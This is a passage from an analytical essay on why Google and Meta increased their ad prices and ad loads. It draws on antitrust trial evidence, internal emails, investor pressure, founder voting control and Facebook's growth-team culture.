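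The exchange mentions investors only once. Google had planned to include a 2 percent increase in commercial searches among its company-wide goals. According to Thakur, Ellen West, who ran investor relations, asked for the search growth figures to be removed because a leak might create expectations among investors. Google hid this target because of concern about investors' expectations, but there is no sign that investors had set it.

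On 6 February Gomes wrote that the search team was "getting too close to the money". He thought it could help investigate a loss of searches but should not help with a loss of revenue, and he worried that growth had become all they were thinking about. Google later called him as a witness. In the US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Transcript of Bench Trial* (2023), he said he had written the email at six in the morning, frustrated about the choice of a shared goal, and that the ads team also cared about the long term. Much of the exchange is about how to measure growth, but a better measure would not have settled his objection to helping with lost revenue, which was about what the search team's job was.

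Google reassigned engineers from Search and Chrome for seven weeks to study why searches had slowed, according to The Star's *Google’s 2019 ‘Code Yellow’ blurred line between search, ads*. The emergency ended in March, when the ads team had met both conditions for ending it. Raghavan told Gomes that "heroic RPM engineering" had solved the revenue problem (RPM is revenue per thousand searches). But he wrote that searches were still weak and that the full-year plan was heading for "a bad miss" without drastic steps. Google had first blamed the shortfall on too few searches, and it got through the emergency by earning more from each one. Raghavan did not say whether the increase came from more ads, higher prices or more useful ads.

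Gomes drafted an annoyed reply but, as far as he could recall, never sent it. He wrote that Google could easily increase searches by making the product worse, for instance by turning off spelling correction. At trial he said he would never have considered this. He was arguing that a target for searches would have a subtly bad influence even on teams that rejected such tricks. The app-store experiment by Rashid and Yoganarasimhan supports him, since people searched more when more ads were in their way.

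Google then adopted a measure that groups related searches. Someone who types "costume" and then "Halloween costume" counts as having one need. So the objection had some effect, at least on what Google counted. Raghavan replaced Gomes as head of search in 2020, for reasons that don't appear in these emails.

### The requests to Chrome

The code yellow had ended, but revenue for the quarter still fell short of analysts' forecasts. Alphabet, the parent company Google had created in 2015, reported the results on 29 April 2019, and its shares fell by more than 7 percent the next day.

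About seven months earlier, Chrome had changed its address bar in a way that led people to make fewer Google searches. The ads team had approved the change beforehand, and Google had expected the loss of searches. Executives now wanted to undo the change. Anil Sabharwal, who ran Chrome, had been willing, but on 30 April he asked them to hold off. Everyone agreed that reversing the change would make Chrome worse for users, he wrote, and some people in a test had noticed the reversal and reported it as a bug. His team had found other ways to increase searches, including improving the suggestions in the address bar and showing searches more prominently there. Fox also thought the change was better for users, but he doubted that it mattered much to them and pointed out that a lot of money was at stake.

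Dischler (2019), in *Important SQV Update*, pressed the case again on 3 May (SQV appears to stand for search query volume). Revenue was again behind plan, and this time he spelled out what would follow:

- The sales team would miss its quota for the second quarter in a row.
- Google would miss "the street's expectations again", contrary to what Ruth Porat, the chief financial officer, had signalled, and the market would punish it.
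- A further fall in the share price would hurt morale among employees in expensive areas.

Dischler asked his colleagues how badly they wanted to hit the quarter's numbers. He raised the reversal again and suggested quick alternatives, such as leaving more space around the search box on Chrome's new-tab page. He also asked about "ranking tweaks", by which he probably meant changes to the order of suggestions in the address bar, since he was writing to the head of Chrome, who had just used "search ranking" in that sense. Search Engine Land's *Google Ads, Search and Chrome bosses discussed to boost ad revenue* instead treats the exchange as evidence against Google's claim to keep a firewall between ads and search results. Dischler also wrote that the Search team was working with his own to bring forward a new mobile layout that would be "very revenue positive". This is more awkward for Google,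 because it is close to what Gomes had said his team should not do.

Dischler said he was proud of Google's "pure approach" and had held back because he did not want to poison any team's culture. The released emails stop before a decision on the reversal.

This is a clear case of share-price pressure, and the founders' voting control did not protect Google from it. Google had promised in 2004 not to give earnings guidance, but investors formed expectations anyway, and according to Dischler, the chief financial officer had helped shape them.

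### Raising the price of an ad

Google can also adjust its auction to earn more without showing more ads. Its staff call these adjustments tunings. *How should AQ think about Pricing?* (2018), an internal paper, described pricing as "small touches all throughout the year".

One of them, known as squashing, raises the click rate that the auction assigns to the runner-up. In the earlier example of the 2002 auction, advertiser B bid 50 cents per click but paid only about 25, enough to match the $10 that a thousand views of A's ad were worth. If the auction treats A's click rate as 1.5 percent instead of 1 percent, those views count as worth $15. B still wins but pays 37.5 cents for each of its 40 clicks. The user sees the same ad in the same place, and Google earns 50 percent more. If the auction raised A's rate above 2 percent, A would win, even though users are four times as likely to click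 on B's ad.

Another tuning, format pricing, adjusts what advertisers pay for larger or more elaborate ads. A third, which Google introduced around 2019, sometimes swaps two ads whose scores are close, so an advertiser that wants to be sure of first place has to bid well above its rival. One engineer argued that the swaps helped Google learn how much an ad's position affects clicks, according to notes released by the US Department of Justice. Another engineer, asked whether this led to better ads, said he hadn't seen that happen.

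The US Department of Justice quoted Dischler's testimony that some tunings had raised prices by 5 percent for the typical advertiser, and that such increases usually raised revenue. He said an increase of 10 percent was "possible" for some searches. Adam Juda, a vice president of product management, agreed that his group sometimes tried to raise prices, but preferred to call the higher prices "better prices or more fair prices". Michael Whinston, an economist who testified for the government, said Google's own tests showed that the company kept about half of any price increase, so a 10 percent increase brought 5 percent more revenue.

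Notes from 2017 suggest that Google's staff thought advertisers would tolerate a 10 percent price increase because accounts making up half of all spending already saw larger swings from week to week. Improving the product could also give Google a reason to raise prices. According to another 2017 document, one purpose of squashing was to recover revenue lost when Google made changes that helped users and advertisers.

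### The 2024 ruling

In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in general search and in the text ads that accompany it. He found that Google could set text ad prices without considering what rivals charged. It had profitably raised them above the competitive level, and had kept the increases small enough for advertisers to mistake them for ordinary fluctuation. He found no monopoly in the broader search advertising market, which includes ads on shopping sites such as Amazon.

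The evidence fairly consistently suggests that Google felt little competitive pressure. Juda told the court that he knew of nobody at Google who had studied prices at Bing, Microsoft's search engine. Dischler wrote in 2016 that Google "never really had market pressure to clean up advertising". Google's staff thought Japan was different, because advertisers there divided their budgets between Google and Yahoo Japan, which reduced the bidding pressure in Google's auction.

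Google replied that a live auction determines prices and that nobody pays more than their maximum bid. This is true but doesn't answer the complaint, because in the example above squashing raises B's price by half and still leaves it well below B's bid. Google's stronger reply was that higher prices can reflect better ads. An ad that brings in more customers is worth more, and the ads-blindness research gave Google a reason to improve quality. But Google's economic expert, Mark Israel, had not done his own statistical study to separate better quality from higher prices. He pointed instead to Google's internal attempt to track something like a quality-adjusted price, which Google paused in late 2019.

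Google said of the code yellow that its ads systems do not affect the unpaid results. The emails support part of its defence. Falling searches did cause concern, Sabharwal resisted a change that would have hurt users, and no released email shows anyone altering the unpaid results for revenue.

In September 2025 Mehta declined to break up the company but ordered it to disclose material changes to its ad auctions. Google appealed in January 2026, and the Justice Department appealed in February, seeking stronger remedies, so the findings on price could still be reversed.

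### Founders who did not intervene

Brin and Page held about 51 percent of Alphabet's votes in 2019. Page was its chief executive and Brin its president, while Sundar Pichai ran Google. In December 2019 the founders gave up their management posts but kept their votes and board seats. The target, the code yellow and the tunings all came before that, so the founders' withdrawal cannot have caused them.

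Neither founder takes part in the released emails. When Thakur wanted to appeal above the finance staff, he asked about going to Pichai. This suggests that Page and Brin were remote from the dispute, but lawyers chose these emails to prove a case about monopoly, and the founders may have discussed revenue elsewhere. Their absence therefore doesn't establish whether they approved or even knew, though it does show that executives could press for more revenue without an order from them. Page and Brin could have replaced the whole board, but they left a target of 20 percent growth in place for most of a decade.

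Because the founders controlled the company, other shareholders could not outvote them. Alphabet was not under pressure to raise money either, since it held more than $100 billion in cash and securities and its revenue grew by 17 percent in the quarter of the emergency. Weak competition explains why price increases were profitable, but it doesn't explain the hurry. Some of the alarm was even about a competitor. When Darin Fisher of the Chrome team forwarded the announcement, he suspected that Microsoft's Edge browser and Windows 10 were taking searches away from Google.

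Internal targets are the explanation that best fits the record. The code yellow began because revenue fell behind a forecast. Without that forecast, the same figures would have meant a good quarter with slowing growth. Dischler's May email shows that share-price pressure made missing a target more painful, and that pressure may also have influenced the target itself. The released documents do not show who set the target at 20 percent or why.

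Targets may also explain why the two decisions differed. Google's long-term measure counted how users reacted to ads, which gave engineers a reason to remove ads that drove clicks down, but it did not count the cost to advertisers. A team that had to satisfy this measure and still deliver 20 percent growth could raise prices, and by 2018 an internal document by Juda described a general belief that there was "more juice" in higher prices than in choosing better ads. The measure was incomplete even for users. In 2019 Google's staff wrote that they had tried and failed to estimate well how much blindness an individual ad causes.

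## Facebook under Mark Zuckerberg's voting control

Mark Zuckerberg appears often in the released documents about Facebook's ads, while Google's founders hardly appear in those about Google's. He has run the company (renamed Meta in 2021) since 2004 and already controlled most of the votes when it went public in May 2012. Since then, investors have objected to several of his decisions. An antitrust trial in 2025 revealed internal discussions of how many ads Facebook should show.

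### The votes and the 2012 letter

After the 2012 public offering, Zuckerberg controlled about 56 percent of the votes, according to Facebook's prospectus, partly because other shareholders had agreed to let him vote their shares. His own Class B shares carry ten votes each, like those of Google's founders. By 2025 he held about 61 percent of the votes with roughly 13 percent of the shares. As at Google, the founder's voting power had grown as early investors sold their shares.

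Shareholders have proposed one vote per share at almost every annual meeting since 2014, and the proposal has always failed. In 2019 it won about a quarter of all votes but, by press estimates, more than 80 percent of the votes cast by outside shareholders. With 61 percent of votes against it, such a proposal fails even if every other shareholder supports it.

Outside shareholders have had more success in court. In 2016 Facebook planned to issue non-voting shares so that Zuckerberg could give away most of his wealth without losing control. Shareholders sued, and Facebook dropped the plan in September 2017, days before a trial at which he was due to testify. The lawsuit did not reduce the control he already had.

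In a letter to prospective shareholders, Zuckerberg wrote that Facebook had begun as a social mission and was not originally meant to be a company. He wrote that "we don't build services to make money; we make money to build better services". He expected the mission to create the most value for shareholders in the long run, so he was not asking them to accept permanently lower returns. The letter set no limit on advertising, and a founder who earns money to build things can always use more of it. A reader who believed the letter could therefore have expected either restraint or many ads.

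### The News Feed change of 2018

On 11 January 2018 Zuckerberg announced that the News Feed, Facebook's main stream of posts, would show more from friends and family and less from publishers and brands. He warned that people would spend less time on Facebook as a result. Facebook's shares fell about 4.5 percent the next day.

When Facebook reported its results on 31 January, it said that showing fewer viral videos in the last quarter of 2017 had reduced use by roughly 50 million hours a day, or about 5 percent. People often attribute that drop to the January change, which came later. Zuckerberg had predicted that the January change would reduce use further, but he did not say by how much.

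Zuckerberg accepted a 5 percent drop in use, a figure that investors watched closely, but revenue rose by 47 percent to $13.0 billion in the same quarter. The motives for the January change were mixed. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021, based on internal documents, that Facebook's staff had hoped it would reverse a decline in comments and other interactions, which they saw as a threat to the business.

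Investors reacted far more strongly in July 2018, when Facebook's finance chief, David Wehner, warned that revenue growth would slow and profit margins would shrink for several years. He cited wider privacy choices for users and new formats that earned less, and the company was also spending heavily on safety and security. The shares fell by 19 percent in a day, wiping out about $119 billion of market value. Facebook kept hiring, and its staff grew from about 25,000 at the end of 2017 to nearly 36,000 a year later. But that same year Zuckerberg also pressed the head of Instagram to meet Wall Street's expectations, so he was willing to disappoint investors over costs but still worried about their revenue expectations.

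### The share-price fall of 2022

Reality Labs is the Meta division that develops virtual-reality headsets, smart glasses and software for what Zuckerberg calls the metaverse. It lost $10.2 billion in 2021. On 3 February 2022, the day after Meta published that figure, its shares fell 26 percent, erasing more than $230 billion of market value. Investors had also learned that Facebook's daily users had declined for the first time, and that Meta expected Apple's new iPhone privacy rules to cost it about $10 billion in revenue in 2022.

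On 24 October 2022 Brad Gerstner of Altimeter Capital, an investment firm that owned Meta shares, published an open letter telling Zuckerberg that Meta had lost investors' confidence by hiring too many people and spending too freely. Two days later Meta forecast still higher costs for 2023, including larger losses at Reality Labs, and its shares fell about 25 percent the next day. By early November they were worth roughly a quarter of their 2021 peak.

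On 9 November Zuckerberg announced that Meta would lay off about 11,000 people, 13 percent of its staff. In March 2023 he announced another 10,000 job cuts. The table compares Altimeter's requests with the figures Meta later reported.

| Altimeter's request | What Meta did |
|---|---|
| Cut staff costs by at least 20 percent | Staff fell from about 87,300 in September 2022 to 67,300 at the end of 2023, or 23 percent |
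| Cut capital spending by at least $5 billion a year, to $25 billion | Spent $32.0 billion in 2022, $28.1 billion in 2023 and $39.2 billion in 2024 |
| Spend no more than $5 billion a year on the metaverse and Reality Labs | Reality Labs lost $16.1 billion in 2023 and $17.7 billion in 2024 |

The job cuts came 16 days after Altimeter's letter, but the timing does not show that the letter caused them. Zuckerberg had already told staff about a hiring freeze in late September. He said he had wrongly assumed that the pandemic surge in internet use would last, and he also pointed to a weaker economy, more competition and the loss of data for targeting ads. Any chief executive might have cut staff in those conditions. The fall in the share price probably added to the pressure, since Meta pays many employees partly in shares, but no public document shows how much it mattered. Zuckerberg increased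 spending on Reality Labs, where Altimeter disagreed with him most directly.

None of the three requests was for more advertising. The clashes of 2018 and 2022 were mainly about costs, and they explain little about why Facebook showed more ads.

### Who raised the ad load

Facebook moved its ads into the mobile feed in 2012 and 2013, and they took up a growing part of it over the following decade. Scott Hemphill, a law professor at New York University, testified for the FTC in *FTC v. Meta*. According to his trial slides (Hemphill 2025), ads made up 6.4 percent of the items in Facebook's feed in the third quarter of 2014, 20.0 percent in the second quarter of 2022, 23.2 percent in January 2023 and 19.7 percent in January 2025.

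The FTC's claim that the load tripled refers to this share. The number of ads a person sees also depends on how far that person scrolls, so it need not have tripled too. Hemphill broke down the growth of revenue from the mobile feed in North America between 2014 and 2022:

| Component | Growth, third quarter of 2014 to second quarter of 2022 |
|---|---|
| Ad load | 3.1 times |
| Revenue per ad shown | 1.9 times |
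| Items shown, including ads | 1.4 times |
| Revenue | 8.1 times |

The first three figures multiply to roughly the fourth. Facebook therefore showed about 4.3 times as many ads. If ad load had stayed at its 2014 level and nothing else had changed, revenue would have grown about 2.7 times instead of 8.1. This comparison overstates the effect of ad load, because advertisers competing for fewer slots would have paid more for each one, but Facebook still could not have grown as it did without more ads.

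John Hegeman, who had run monetization at Meta, gave the most direct evidence of a motive. *Meta apps' ads increased to satisfy Wall Street* (May, 2025) reports his testimony that he and other executives had sometimes raised the average ad load on Facebook and Instagram to meet revenue targets. The targets he described were Meta's own, though the article presents the decisions as attempts to satisfy Wall Street. The two are connected, because investors watch whether Meta reaches its projections. The reported testimony does not show that investors set the targets, or how much of the tripling came from such decisions.

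The trial documents contain similar reasoning. *Federal Trade Commission's Post-Trial Findings of Fact* (FTC, 2025) cites an instruction at Meta to hold back any quality improvement that cost money until total revenue was running "meaningfully above forecast". In another message, an employee reported the decision from a meeting with Zuckerberg that Meta would not, for now, spend its "current excess revenue" on improving how users felt about the company. That decision is harder to explain by a missed target, because revenue was already above what Meta needed. The FTC chose both excerpts to prove a monopoly and quoted only a few words of each, so the rest of the discussion may have included better reasons.

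Some executives wanted to limit ads. In 2021 Chris Cox, the chief product officer, opposed placing an ad in the first position of the feed and worried that Meta was already "squeezing" too much from its users. Zuckerberg also understood that ads made the product worse for users, and told the board that ad load was a "tax" on it, but he weighed this against revenue. In 2018 he favoured a slightly lower ad load on Facebook, balanced by a higher one on Instagram.

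Meta varies the number of ads it shows each person. An internal document from 2020 describes software that predicts how much each person will cut back their use of the apps in response to more ads, and shows fewer ads to those who would cut back most. Another rule reduced ads for people who used the apps little. Meta found that teenagers and young adults were especially sensitive to additional ads, while older users and people who had been on Facebook for longer tended to get higher ad loads. Individual loads therefore vary widely around the average of 20 percent, and the people most attached to the service see the most ads.

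### How much use the ads cost

Meta's experiments suggest that most people mind the ads only slightly. Users who saw no ads spent 7 percent more time on Facebook, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025). Meta estimated that cutting teenagers' ad load by 80 percent would make them use Facebook only 3 percent more often. In Europe, where regulators required versions without ads, Meta charged €5.99 a month for them on the web and €7.99 in the apps, and fewer than 0.01 percent of users subscribed. The subscriptions are weaker evidence than the experiment, because people who dislike the ads may still refuse to pay for something that used to be free.

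The experiment may have missed part of the harm. In early 2018, while discussing ad load, Meta's executives recognised that the space taken by ads could instead show more posts from friends and more suggestions of people to add. Suppose an ad pushes Ana's holiday photo out of Ben's feed. Ana gets one fewer comment and becomes a little less likely to post again. Her next photo would have appeared in many people's feeds, including some in the group without ads, so both groups have less to look at. A randomized test of individual users understates the total harm because comparing the groups leaves out the loss they share.

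The FTC cited several Meta studies in which seeing friends' posts encouraged people to post and to use the apps more. The size of this effect is uncertain. When Facebook increased friends' content by 20 percent in some users' feeds and reduced it by 20 percent in others, time on the service hardly changed in either group, although this test had the same limitation.

If the measured loss is accurate, Facebook was far from the point where showing more ads would reduce total ad views. Suppose the ad load rose from 20 to 30 percent and each additional ad reduced use as much as the existing ones did. Use would fall by about 3.5 percent, but people would still see 45 percent more ads. Meta didn't go that far. Perhaps additional ads would have sold for much less or annoyed people more, or executives such as Cox held the load down. They may also have believed that the tests understated the loss.

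### The dispute over competition

The FTC's argument that users had few alternatives depended on how it defined the market. It counted only apps for keeping up with friends and family, which left Meta's two apps competing mainly with Snapchat. Meta's surveys supported the FTC's claim that more ads made the service worse. In a 2020 survey of Facebook users, the four most common complaints in the United States were all about ads.

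Hemphill also pointed to Meta's profits. Another FTC witness estimated that the company had earned a return of 36 to 41 percent a year on its investments, when investors would have required about 10 percent. Hemphill argued that Meta was in effect charging attached users more by showing them extra ads, as a company with monopoly power would.

Meta answered that its ads had become better. It said that an ad for something a person wants to buy distracts them less than an irrelevant one, and that people had become steadily more likely to buy or subscribe after seeing an ad. The FTC replied that Meta had kept this benefit for itself by showing more ads as they improved, and that a company with stronger rivals would have improved its ads without showing more of them.

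Dennis Carlton, an economist who testified for Meta, pointed out that ad load did not rise consistently with a person's number of friends. It also did not rise on holidays, when people have the most reason to look at family photos. He reasoned that if Meta were exploiting the wish to keep up with friends, it was missing obvious opportunities. The FTC answered that companies which charge different customers different prices never do so perfectly.

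John List, another economist on Meta's side, modelled Facebook and Instagram as separate companies and argued that they might show more ads. If additional ads on Instagram lower the price of ads on Facebook, Meta bears that loss, but an independent Instagram can ignore it. Users switching between the apps has the opposite effect. If more ads on Instagram drive away 100 minutes of use and 30 of those minutes go to Facebook, an independent Instagram loses all 100 but Meta loses only 70, which gives Meta more reason to add ads.

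Which effect is larger depends on whether Meta can influence ad prices. If advertisers can easily buy space elsewhere, a few more ads on Instagram barely change the price, and only the effect on users remains. The FTC noted that Meta itself claimed to face strong competition for advertisers. Once List's model accounted for this competition, it predicted that combining the two companies had raised ad load significantly, so Meta's argument for the merger depended on its having more power over advertisers than its experts were willing to claim.

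All these experts had taken sides. Carlton and List testified for Meta, and Judge James Boasberg criticised Hemphill for lobbying the FTC to bring the case, as the law firm Steptoe recounts in *musings on meta*.

### The 2025 ruling and the appeal

Boasberg ruled for Meta on 18 November 2025. He found that TikTok and YouTube belonged in the same market as Facebook and Instagram, and that Meta had no monopoly in it. He agreed with the FTC that users would rather see fewer ads, and rejected testimony from Meta's witnesses that ads were harmless. But he thought users disliked ads only mildly, and that better ads and new features had made up for the higher ad load.

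He reasoned partly that Meta would have raised its ad load to today's level years ago if that had been profitable then. Meta was probably already showing as many ads as users would tolerate, so it could profitably add more only if the ads became less of a burden. Meta's internal rule to raise ad load only while ad quality was increasing supported this argument, as did the rising rate of purchases.

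This argument assumes that Meta always sets the most profitable ad load, and Hegeman's testimony makes that doubtful. If executives could raise the load when revenue fell short of a target, either they had been showing fewer ads than they profitably could, or they were taking revenue from later years to fill a gap in the current one. The argument also fits poorly with the judge's own finding that users hardly react to ads, because people who barely notice the load are not close to the limit of what they will tolerate. This doesn't prove a monopoly, but it does mean that better ads alone may not explain the increase.

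The judge said good management or successful risky investments could explain Meta's high profits, and that the FTC had not compared Meta with other successful technology companies. He accepted that Meta shows more ads to people who react less to them, but said cinemas with student discounts also charge customers different prices without being monopolies.

Meta's response to TikTok is the clearest evidence of how competition affected ad load. In 2020, Meta's board heard that TikTok's growth would cost the company about $3 billion in advertising revenue. Meta responded with Reels, short videos from strangers that an algorithm selects, and showed fewer ads among them than in the main feed. Executives knew that the shift to Reels would reduce revenue in the short term, and both sides at the trial agreed on this but drew opposite conclusions. The FTC argued that the lower ad load on Reels showed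 how Meta behaved when it had to compete. Boasberg replied that a monopolist would be unlikely to push people away from its more profitable product. Under either interpretation, competition for users' time led Meta to accept fewer ads where that competition was strongest.

The FTC filed a notice of appeal on 20 January 2026, according to AFP's *US regulator appeals Meta's court victory in monopoly case* (2026). Boasberg had required proof that Meta was a monopoly at the time of the trial. The FTC's main argument, as summarised in Law360's *Federal Trade Commission v. Meta Platforms, Inc*, is that he should have looked at the market as it was in December 2020, when it sued. The date matters for the ad-load evidence because much of the increase in ads came in 2020 or earlier, and Boasberg himself wrote that apps for friends and family may have been a separate market then.

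More than two dozen states supported the appeal in June, in a brief led by Texas (Texas Attorney General, *Amici Curiae in Support of Appellant*). The court had not yet scheduled a hearing. On 27 August the Washington Legal Foundation, which favours free markets, filed a brief asking the appeals court to uphold the ruling (*WLF Asks D.C. Circuit to Reject FTC’s Implausible Antitrust Accusation Against Meta*, 2026). The judges could still send the case back with instructions to assess Meta's power as of an earlier date.

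### Limits on the cost of fighting scam ads

Documents that Reuters reported on in November 2025 show that Meta estimated internally in late 2024 that about 10 percent of that year's revenue, or $16 billion, would come from ads for scams and banned goods. Meta banned an advertiser only if its systems calculated at least a 95 percent chance of fraud. It charged suspicious advertisers below that threshold more as a deterrent, and so also earned more from those who stayed.

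According to documents reported by Reuters, the team that checked suspicious advertisers in the first half of 2025 could not take any action that would cost Meta more than 0.15 percent of its total revenue, or about $135 million out of $90 billion. In the same documents, Meta set goals for reducing the share of revenue from scams and banned goods over the following years, so it did intend to act, but only as fast as its revenue plan allowed.

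Meta spokesman Andy Stone said the documents gave a selective and distorted view. He called the 10 percent estimate rough and too broad because it included many legitimate ads, and said the 0.15 percent figure came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit. He also said user reports of scam ads had fallen by 58 percent in 18 months, which is real progress if people still report scams as readily as before.

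Even a projection of lost revenue can act as a limit if managers must explain why they exceeded it. If Reuters is right about how Meta used the figure, the company treated fraud reduction like the other improvements it postponed until revenue was above forecast. The report also somewhat weakens Boasberg's finding that ads had improved. Better targeting can show people more ads they want while many fraudulent ads remain, and the average purchase rate would not measure the harm to people who were cheated.

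### What investors got from a founder they could not remove

Voting control freed Zuckerberg from shareholder votes but only partly from other investor pressure. The common reading that it freed him from investors, who still got the monetization they wanted, therefore overstates his independence. No shareholder could force him to adopt equal voting or close Reality Labs. His 2022 staff cut was smaller than Altimeter had asked for, but after further cuts in 2023 the staff had shrunk by 23 percent. The share price was one of several reasons for the cuts.

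The second half is accurate as a description, since ad load and revenue both rose enormously. But it suggests that investors got something Zuckerberg would otherwise have refused, and there is little evidence for that. He called ads a tax, but the public record has no example of him trying to reduce Facebook's total ad revenue and giving way to shareholders. The message about excess revenue suggests he was content with the result. Hegeman's testimony shows that Facebook sometimes raised ad load to meet revenue targets, and share-price pressure may have influenced those targets. Investors and Zuckerberg mostly wanted the same thing from advertising but disagreed about how to spend the money.

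That disagreement has led to another explanation, that Facebook's ads paid for projects investors disliked. This is true in accounting terms. The table uses figures from Meta's annual reports, and its profit column covers Facebook, Instagram, Messenger and WhatsApp, which earn almost all their revenue from ads.

| Year | Operating profit from the apps ($ billion) | Reality Labs' operating loss ($ billion) | Loss as a share of that profit |
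|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 28.5 | 4.5 | 16% |
| 2020 | 39.3 | 6.6 | 17% |
| 2021 | 56.9 | 10.2 | 18% |
| 2022 | 42.7 | 13.7 | 32% |
| 2023 | 62.9 | 16.1 | 26% |
| 2024 | 87.1 | 17.7 | 20% |

It is harder to show that Facebook added ads because of these projects. Ad load did rise as the losses grew between mid-2022 and January 2023, from 20.0 to 23.2 percent. But by January 2025 it had fallen to 19.7 percent, although Reality Labs was losing more than ever. These few data points count against a close link between losses and ad load, but they can't settle the matter, particularly since Facebook's feed was also changing as Reels spread.

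Meta also did not need the extra ads to afford Reality Labs. In 2024 it made an operating profit of $69.4 billion after paying for the division's losses. If advertising revenue had been a tenth lower, with no savings elsewhere, Meta would still have made about $53 billion. Zuckerberg had the votes and the money to show fewer ads and keep funding Reality Labs, though profits would have been lower and the share price probably would have been too.

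## Facebook's growth team and its measures

In 2008 Facebook stopped growing at around 90 million users. Chamath Palihapitiya, who ran its developer platform and monetization, proposed to Zuckerberg that the company focus on one measure, monthly active users, and built a team to raise it. The team's methods spread through the company. If they also explain the rising ad load, Facebook may have come to show that many ads without anyone there deciding to.

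### A team with one number

Zuckerberg later told the journalist Steven Levy that Facebook had "hit a wall", according to *The People Deliberately Killing Facebook*, an article in the critic's newsletter Where's Your Ed At that draws on Levy's history of the company. A monthly active user is anyone who uses the service at least once in a month, so someone who visits once counts as much as someone who spends hours there every day.

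In a research note from his investment firm, Social Capital, Palihapitiya credits his team with taking Facebook from 50 million users to over 700 million. This is generous, because Facebook had already passed 50 million when its growth stalled at 90 million, and a network that people join to find their friends tends to keep spreading. Facebook reached 1 billion monthly users in summer 2012 and 2.32 billion by the end of 2018, according to the World Economic Forum's *How Facebook grew from 0 to 2.3 billion users in 15 years* (2019).

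At first the team concentrated on attracting new users. Then it began to track people who left and people who came back, as Naomi Gleit, an early Facebook employee, recalled in an interview summarised by Growth Talent:

net growth = new users − users who left + users who returned

The number of users who left and the number who returned both turned out to be much larger than the number of new users. Suppose that in one month 10 million people join, 30 million stop using the service and 28 million return, for a net gain of 8 million. Attracting 10 percent more new users would add 1 million to that gain, while reducing departures by 10 percent would add 3 million.

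The team's best-known goal was for each new user to have seven friends within ten days. People who reached it were more likely to stay, but some would have stayed anyway because they already knew many people on Facebook. Only an experiment could show whether adding friends made people stay. The team tested changes to the sign-up process, encouraged new users to upload their address books, and used the contacts to suggest friends. Notifications about friends' activity then drew people back.

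In February 2015, the growth team wanted Facebook's Android app to read users' call logs to improve friend suggestions, according to emails that a British parliamentary committee published in 2018. A product manager thought this was risky for the company's reputation, but expected the team to "charge ahead and do it". Another employee wrote that the team was exploring a way to avoid showing users Android's permission screen. Facebook said that the feature was optional and that users had to agree to it.

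Several of the team's leaders became senior executives. Javier Olivan, who had run international growth, became chief operating officer in 2022 and still held the post in July 2026, according to Meta's *Form 4* (2026), a share-trading disclosure. Alex Schultz became chief marketing officer in 2020. Gleit has been at Meta for 19 years, longer than any other executive except Zuckerberg.

### How small changes become a policy

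In the cultural explanation, managers give a team a number to raise and judge its members by how far they raise it. An engineer who wants a promotion then looks for changes that will show benefits in an experiment of a few weeks. Extra clicks show up immediately, but annoyance may take a year to change people's habits, as it did in Pandora's experiment and in Google's research on ads blindness. A reviewer therefore sees a gain and little or no harm, and approves the change.

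Suppose an ads team may release any change that raises revenue in a test without reducing use by more than 0.5 percent. It releases 20 changes, each of which raises revenue by 1 percent and reduces use by 0.2 percent in tests. Together they raise revenue by 22 percent and reduce use by about 4 percent. If the eventual loss of use is three times what the tests showed, as it roughly was at Pandora, use ends up 11 percent lower and the revenue gain shrinks to about 13 percent. Because each change complied with the rule, nobody had to decide whether 13 percent more revenue was worth 11 percent less use.

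Short tests can mislead a team even about the number it is trying to raise. *Notifications: why less is more* (2022), by Meta's data scientists, describes an experiment in which some Facebook users received far fewer notifications. They used the app less at first, but after about a year they used it more than they would have otherwise. A team judged on the first month would have kept the extra notifications. Meta caught this mistake, but companies are more likely to publish mistakes they corrected than ones they did not.

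In other cases, teams knew about the harm but prioritized the measure. The New York Times reported in 2020 that Facebook had tested software to show people fewer posts that users considered "bad for the world". It worked, but people opened Facebook less often, so the company chose a weaker version. New Public's *Three billion people using one website… what could go wrong?*, a review of a book by the journalist Jeff Horwitz, describes a message-forwarding feature that helped hoaxes spread. The Messenger team defended the feature because it helped them meet their goals.

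### What the bonus records show

Facebook disclosed in its 2012 prospectus and in later statements to shareholders how it set executives' bonuses. It multiplied each executive's target bonus by a rating of the executive and a rating of the company. A board committee set the company rating after looking at a list of priorities.

| Period | Priorities concerning use and revenue | Company rating |
|---|---|---|
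| 2011 | More users and engagement, strong revenue growth | 105%, then 100% |
| 2014 | More users, more time spent and "utility", revenue growth | 115%, then 110% |
| 2019 | Building the business by supporting the companies that use Facebook; no mention of user numbers or time spent | 110% in both halves |
| 2025 | "Build awesome things", "Make our business successful" | 115% |

The priorities had no fixed weights, and the committee could decide as it liked. The company rating stayed between 100 and 115 percent in all these periods, while until at least 2019 an executive's individual rating could be anything from 0 to 300 percent. The company-wide goals therefore affected executives' bonuses much less than their superiors' opinion of their work did. The cultural explanation depends mostly on what managers rewarded in ordinary engineers, which these filings don't cover.

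In February 2019 Zuckerberg changed the company-wide part of the bonus for nearly 36,000 employees. *Facebook's Employee Bonuses Now Hinge on 'Social' Progress* (Lev-Ram, 2019) reports that the old formula included user growth, more sharing and product quality. The new one included progress on social problems such as misinformation, but Mike Schroepfer, the chief technology officer, admitted that Facebook had no easy formula for measuring that progress.

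The committee still used the old measures when it rated the company's performance in 2025. It considered revenue growth of 22 percent, an average of 3.58 billion daily users in December and continued growth in engagement, according to Meta's *2026 Proxy Statement* (2026). None of these measures was in that year's list of priorities. The committee may have relied on them because they were available and precise, or because Meta's leaders still cared about them.

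### Bosworth's memo

Andrew Bosworth bluntly defended the growth team in an internal memo called "The Ugly", posted on 18 June 2016. Press Herald reports that he was overseeing Facebook's advertising and business platform at the time. He wrote that "anything that allows us to connect more people more often" was in effect good, even if someone died because of bullying or a terrorist attack planned on Facebook. He argued that this justified all the growth team's work, including "questionable contact importing practices" and "subtle language" that kept people searchable by their friends. He also claimed that Facebook would be less than half its size without such tactics.

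BuzzFeed News published the memo in March 2018. Bosworth responded that he had not agreed with it even when he wrote it and had wanted to start a debate. Zuckerberg said he and most people at Facebook had strongly disagreed with it. The Next Web's *Top Facebook exec defended data collection in leaked 2016 memo* (2018) reprints both replies and the full text. VentureBeat (2018) reported that Bosworth also said the debate had improved Facebook's tools.

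Even if Bosworth was only being provocative about the ethics, his description of the methods is still evidence. He was writing for colleagues who knew how the growth team worked, and the emails about call logs describe similar behaviour. His estimate of the team's effect on Facebook's size is weaker evidence because he gave no figures. Despite the memo, he is now Meta's chief technology officer.

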